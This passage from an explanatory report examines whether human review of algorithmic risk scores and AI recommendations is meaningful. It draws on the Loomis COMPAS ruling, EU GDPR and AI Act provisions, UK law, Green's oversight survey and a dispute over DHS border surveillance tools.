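A system could also name several actions and the conditions for each. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested one that does this. For one frail patient whose cancer might have returned, it suggested targeted radiotherapy if tests confirmed the cancer and the patient's lungs could tolerate treatment, and gentler care if not. A doctor who knew something about the patient's lungs could see where that knowledge affected the recommendation.

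The researchers scored treatment plans from 250 physicians by how fully they covered requirements set by experts. The average was 53.4 out of 100 without help, 61.1 with a reference search tool that used the same medical knowledge base, and 66.3 with the conditional system. These scores measure completeness, so they don't show whether physicians noticed bad advice. The system's own plans scored about 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help, which suggests that physicians left out much of what it could offer.

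### Withholding the output in uncertain cases

McLaughlin and Spiess propose hiding a model's output when its prediction is uncertain. If a judge expects extra blame for contradicting a score, the harm from that fear can outweigh the value of the information in an uncertain score.

Suppose a tool rates defendants from 0 to 100 using court records, and a judge rates them from 0 to 100 using what they say in court. A defendant's risk, in percent, is the average of the two ratings. A wrongful release and a wrongful detention each carry a loss of 1, so the judge should release anyone whose risk is 50% or less. But the judge reads any tool rating above 50 as advice to detain, and expects an extra penalty of 2 for a wrongful release that goes against that advice. When the tool's rating is above 50, the judge therefore releases only defendants whose risk is 25% or less.

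Suppose the tool rates 100 defendants at 55, and the judge's own ratings of them are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Even a defendant whom the judge rates at 0 has a risk of 27.5%, so the judge detains all 100. About 47.5 of them would have complied.

Now suppose the court hides every tool rating from 45 to 55. The judge treats a missing rating as a 50 and no longer fears contradicting the tool. The judge releases the 50 defendants with the lower personal ratings, of whom about 20 don't comply, and detains the other 50, of whom about 17.5 would have complied. The total loss falls to 37.5.

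The table compares this with what happens when the tool is much more certain:

| Loss per 100 defendants | Shown, judge fears no penalty | Shown, judge fears the penalty | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool rating of 55 | 37.4 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Tool rating of 90 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 |

At 55, the judge learns so little from the rating that hiding it loses only 0.1, while removing the fear gains 10. At 90, the judge should detain nearly everyone anyway, so the fear does little harm, and hiding the rating would deprive the judge of useful information. The court should therefore hide only the middling ratings.

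If the tool gives only recommendations, adding a "no recommendation" option can give the judge more information, because getting no recommendation shows that the case is close. If people follow one recommendation too readily, McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest giving it less often.

The remedy works only if judges treat a missing score as neutral. If the court hid only scores just above 50, judges would soon learn that a blank meant "somewhat risky" and might fear contradicting that too. McLaughlin and Spiess support their proposal with mathematics but offer no evidence from real courts. Douglas County's caseworkers might not miss the hidden scores, since they already found middling ones useless.

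Hiding uncertain scores also doesn't keep confident mistakes from reviewers. If a rule had hidden only mid-range scores, Allegheny County's screeners would still have seen any low scores that the software fault produced, and would have had to catch those mistakes themselves.

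## When human review counts as meaningful in law

Agencies that count on staff to correct a model's mistakes often rely on them in their legal defence too. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. A person makes the final decision.
2. That person can judge whether the model's output is right.
3. That person may reject the output.
4. The decision is therefore not automated, and the review adequately protects the person it affects.

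The conclusion makes two claims that need different support. Whether a decision is automated depends on how a particular law defines "automated", and under some definitions the first premise is enough to support the claim. What reviewers do determines whether the review protects anyone.

Each premise can fail. An official who signs whatever the score implies makes the final decision only formally. A reviewer who gets no reasons for a score may be unable to judge it. Australia's aged-care assessors may not reject a funding level they think is wrong. Even if all three premises hold, the review may still fail to protect people. A benefits caseworker with 40 claims a day may be able to spot ten bad recommendations and have the authority to reject them, but have time to reject only four.

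### A secret score in a Wisconsin sentence

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison, or for how long. The judge cited the scores anyway when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

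Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the vendor kept its method secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that he could check the 21 answers about his record that the report listed, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and that the judge had seen the same report. But neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the answers became a score, so confirming the number of arrests could not show whether the model gave them too much weight.

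The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider the scores when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but not as the "determinative" factor, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Each report must include warnings that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about racial disparities. A judge can learn from these warnings that a score might be wrong, but not whether it is wrong about this defendant or how far to discount it.

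"Determinative" could mean two things. Suppose a judge gives three points for the seriousness of a crime, two for the defendant's history and two for a high score, and rules out probation at six or more points. The score can't rule out probation by itself, so in one sense it is not determinative. In another sense it is, because the total is seven with the score and five without it, so the score is the reason this defendant doesn't get probation.

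Loomis's sentence met a test based on the second meaning. The judge had said at a later hearing that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same". If that is true, the sentence did not depend on the score. But the judge said it while defending the sentence against a challenge, and people are bad at noticing what has influenced them. The participants in Green and Chen's experiment seem to have given risk more weight without realising it. No court can repeat a single sentencing with the score hidden, so the judge's word was the best evidence it had.

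Green (2022), one of the researchers behind that experiment, sees a contradiction in the ruling. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, and that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any. This objection succeeds if "determinative" has the second meaning. If it has the first, the ruling allows a score to change the outcome of a close case as long as other factors also count.

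In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack proposed a different distinction, under which judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Roggensack defined relying on it as depending on it or placing full confidence in it. In the points example, the judge considers three factors and places full confidence in none of them, but the sentence still depends on the score.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, raised a problem with the second premise. The court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works, and "few answers were available". It had also turned down the vendor's request to file a brief. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. The ruling therefore relies on trial judges to weigh a tool that the state's highest court had struggled to understand even with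 the lawyers' help.

### When the score itself is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. All of them require safeguards, such as the chance to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. The word "solely" gives organisations an obvious way to avoid these rules by putting a person between the model and the decision.

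The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

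The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

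This shifts attention from who signs the decision to how much the score determines it. But the result rests on a factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A different finding could lead to a different result, and the Court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. Near-automatic refusal meets the standard. The US admissions officers presumably would not, since their decisions hardly changed with the score. It is less clear whether the Dane County judge would, since the recommendations influenced the judge only somewhat.

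Even a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a bank depends on the score, since the bank might refuse the same people after seeing the unpaid debts that SCHUFA used.

The judgment's reach is less clear when an agency builds its own model. The Court was worried about a gap between the company that knew the scoring method and the company that made the final choice. A benefits office that scores its own claimants does both, so it has no such gap. Its score may still play what the Court called a "determining role", but one of the Court's main reasons for treating the score as the decision would be weaker.

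### What an explanation must contain

In 2025 the Court considered what a person can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet the information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides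 how much she may see. In Loomis's case, nobody outside the company that made COMPAS had to examine how it weighed his answers.

An explanation of this kind could also help a reviewer notice a mistake in the score. But the right to one belongs to the person affected, not the reviewer, and it covers decisions that count as automated. An agency could therefore add a reviewer who gets no reasons for the score, then argue that the person affected has no right to them either.

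### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's published text, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" output from most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, which can include decisions where a person reviewed the output. Someone who believes such a decision significantly harms them can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc argues that this right may have limited practical effect, because it overlaps with the GDPR right and applies only to high-risk systems. It should matter most for decisions that a person has reviewed, because the GDPR right may not cover them.

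But an agency may not know what role the system played. It can tell a man that his caseworker saw a score of 8, but unless it has measured how much its staff depend on the score, it can't tell him whether the caseworker would have decided differently after seeing a 5.

*Article 14* of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it, also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, since flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan who had trained to question AI.

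*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the agency decides how many cases each official handles and whether an override needs a supervisor's approval. The official in the earlier example, who has time for only four overrides, needs a smaller caseload more than a warning.

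Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts 30% of wrong matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 9%. If the same lookalikes fool them both, the figure could be as high as 30%, the same as with one reviewer.

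Most of these duties do not apply yet. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk obligations, which were due to start that August. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how organisations use them, such as to decide on benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists the postponed rules as Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

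Article 86 is in a later chapter, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which makes it uncertain whether anyone can use the new right to an explanation before December 2027.

### "Meaningful" involvement in UK law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

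A token reviewer should fail this test. The Information Commissioner's Office had already said in its 2020 guidance, which Green quotes, that a decision did not escape the rules just because a person had "rubber-stamped" it. In its audit guidance, the regulator asks for override logs. These can expose a reviewer who never disagrees, but they can't prove that anyone else's involvement was meaningful.

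The Act also loosens the restriction on automated decisions. Organisations can generally make significant decisions without human involvement if they tell the people affected and let them comment, request human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pretend that someone reviewed it. But more people may have to ask for human intervention after a decision has harmed them.

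### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He found three approaches:

| Approach | Policies |
|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 |
| Emphasise that staff have discretion | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 |

The first two approaches, which account for 34 of the 41 policies, mostly concern who makes the decision and whether that person may disagree. Officials can check both by reading the rules. Only the third deals much with whether the reviewer can judge the output. Policies taking this approach suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm, be able to override it and consider all relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm, but none precisely defines meaningful oversight.

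Green argues that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight that human-review policies require. In Green's view, the policies do further harm by reassuring the public about tools that agencies should not be using. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

Green's evidence dates from 2022 or earlier, and much of it comes from experiments with members of the public. He acknowledges that Allegheny County's staff overrode many errors. Later research is also mixed. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than their algorithm, but Northampton County's child welfare supervisors used a score with full discretion and later reports of maltreatment fell. Green's proposal depends only on the claim that a legislature can't assume human oversight will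 work, and the evidence supports that claim, though it doesn't show that oversight always fails.

He would make agencies justify a high-stakes tool before they adopt it. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
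|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly or only people; tool used only as far as research shows it helps | People only |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only people; tool used only as far as research shows it helps |

Sentencing requires a great deal of discretion, and Green considers a tool trustworthy only if its workings can be inspected. By this standard, COMPAS should not have been in Loomis's report.

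Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with a tool would first have to show that the combination succeeds. Researchers would test it on members of the public, then on the professionals who would use the tool, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. The agency would also have to publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

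These tests could be expensive, and a small agency could take years to collect enough cases. The proposal also requires testing for new tools but not for existing practice. If officials make worse decisions without the tool, the delay harms people. Agencies could reduce both problems by sharing evidence about tools they have in common, provided their staff use the tools in similar ways.

### Gross errors and responsibility

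Human review may be worthwhile even if reviewers can't improve on a model's ordinary predictions. A person who knows the case can notice that a score belongs to somebody else or that half the data are missing. Screeners in Allegheny County investigated many children whose scores were too low because of a software fault, although they may not have known the scores were wrong.

This benefit doesn't justify letting reviewers override anything they like. Suppose a fault affects 10 of 10,000 claims and reviewers catch 8 of them. They also override the model in 200 other claims and are right in 90 of those. Their overrides correct 98 decisions but make 110 others wrong, leaving the office with 12 fewer correct decisions than if it had always followed the model. The office would do better to limit overrides to evident faults, unless each fault did far more harm than an ordinary mistake. It could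 then fairly tell a court that its reviewers catch faults, but not that they correct the model's judgment.

The other common defence of human review is that somebody must answer for the decision. An official can give reasons, face questions and lose their job. If a judge explains on the record how a score affected a sentence, as Abrahamson wanted, an appeal court can examine that explanation.

But the person held responsible for a decision may have had little control over it. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

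Green's main example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they had put an unreliable system into use.

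Australia's assessment delegates are a clearer case of responsibility without control than the detective. Better detective work might have exposed the false match, but the delegates formally make a decision whose result they can't change. If the algorithm gets the amount wrong, disciplining the delegate wouldn't help prevent the next mistake.

An agency can fairly hold a reviewer responsible for an error that the reviewer had the information, authority and time to correct. If any of these was missing, the responsibility lies mainly with whoever chose the tool, wrote the rules or set the caseload. Green's written justification would help because it would identify the managers who decided that human review was good enough.

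### The dispute over Homeland Security's tools

The US Department of Homeland Security has used the first premise to explain why some of its immigration enforcement tools do not need extra safeguards. A White House memo from April 2025 requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, such as impact assessments, staff training and a way to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

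The department concluded that several tools the memo presumes to be high-impact were not. Emily Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward writing in a personal capacity, disputes this in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). According to Froude, the department says that a person always reviews the output before acting, and that it does not fully rely on the output when making decisions.

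One of the tools is a border surveillance tower that detects objects, assesses whether they are likely to be people and alerts border agents. The department says the AI only notifies agents that it has detected something. This is a reasonable point about arrests, because an agent who responds to an alert still has to find out who is there, and the arrest would normally rest on what the agent learns. If the alert was for a cow, nobody's rights are affected. If every tool that drew an official's attention to something were high-impact, a simple motion sensor might need an impact assessment.

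Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. Even an encounter without an arrest can have a significant effect on a migrant. On this view, the relevant decision is where to send the agents, and the tower's output is a principal basis for that decision.

Douglas County's child welfare teams looked at risk scores and hardly ever changed their plans, so Froude's broader argument that people can't review an AI output without being influenced by it goes too far. The case against the tower doesn't need this argument. Even if agents assessed every alert perfectly, they would still mostly encounter people the tower had flagged, because their review would come too late to undo the effect of the alerts on whom they looked for.

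The department's reason, as Froude reports it, also doesn't fit the memo's definition. If agents do not "fully" rely on an alert, then it isn't their only basis for acting. But under the memo, the test is whether the alert is *a* principal basis, and a decision can have more than one. To justify its position under that definition, the department would need to show that alerts play only a minor part in the decision, or that the decision has no significant effect on anyone.

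Dispatch records could help with the first question. If agents responded to nearly every alert and rarely went anywhere without one, it would be hard to call the alerts a minor factor. If they ignored most alerts and relied mainly on patrols and tips, the department's position would be stronger. The records can't show whether being stopped by armed agents is a significant effect, which depends on how broadly officials or courts read the memo.
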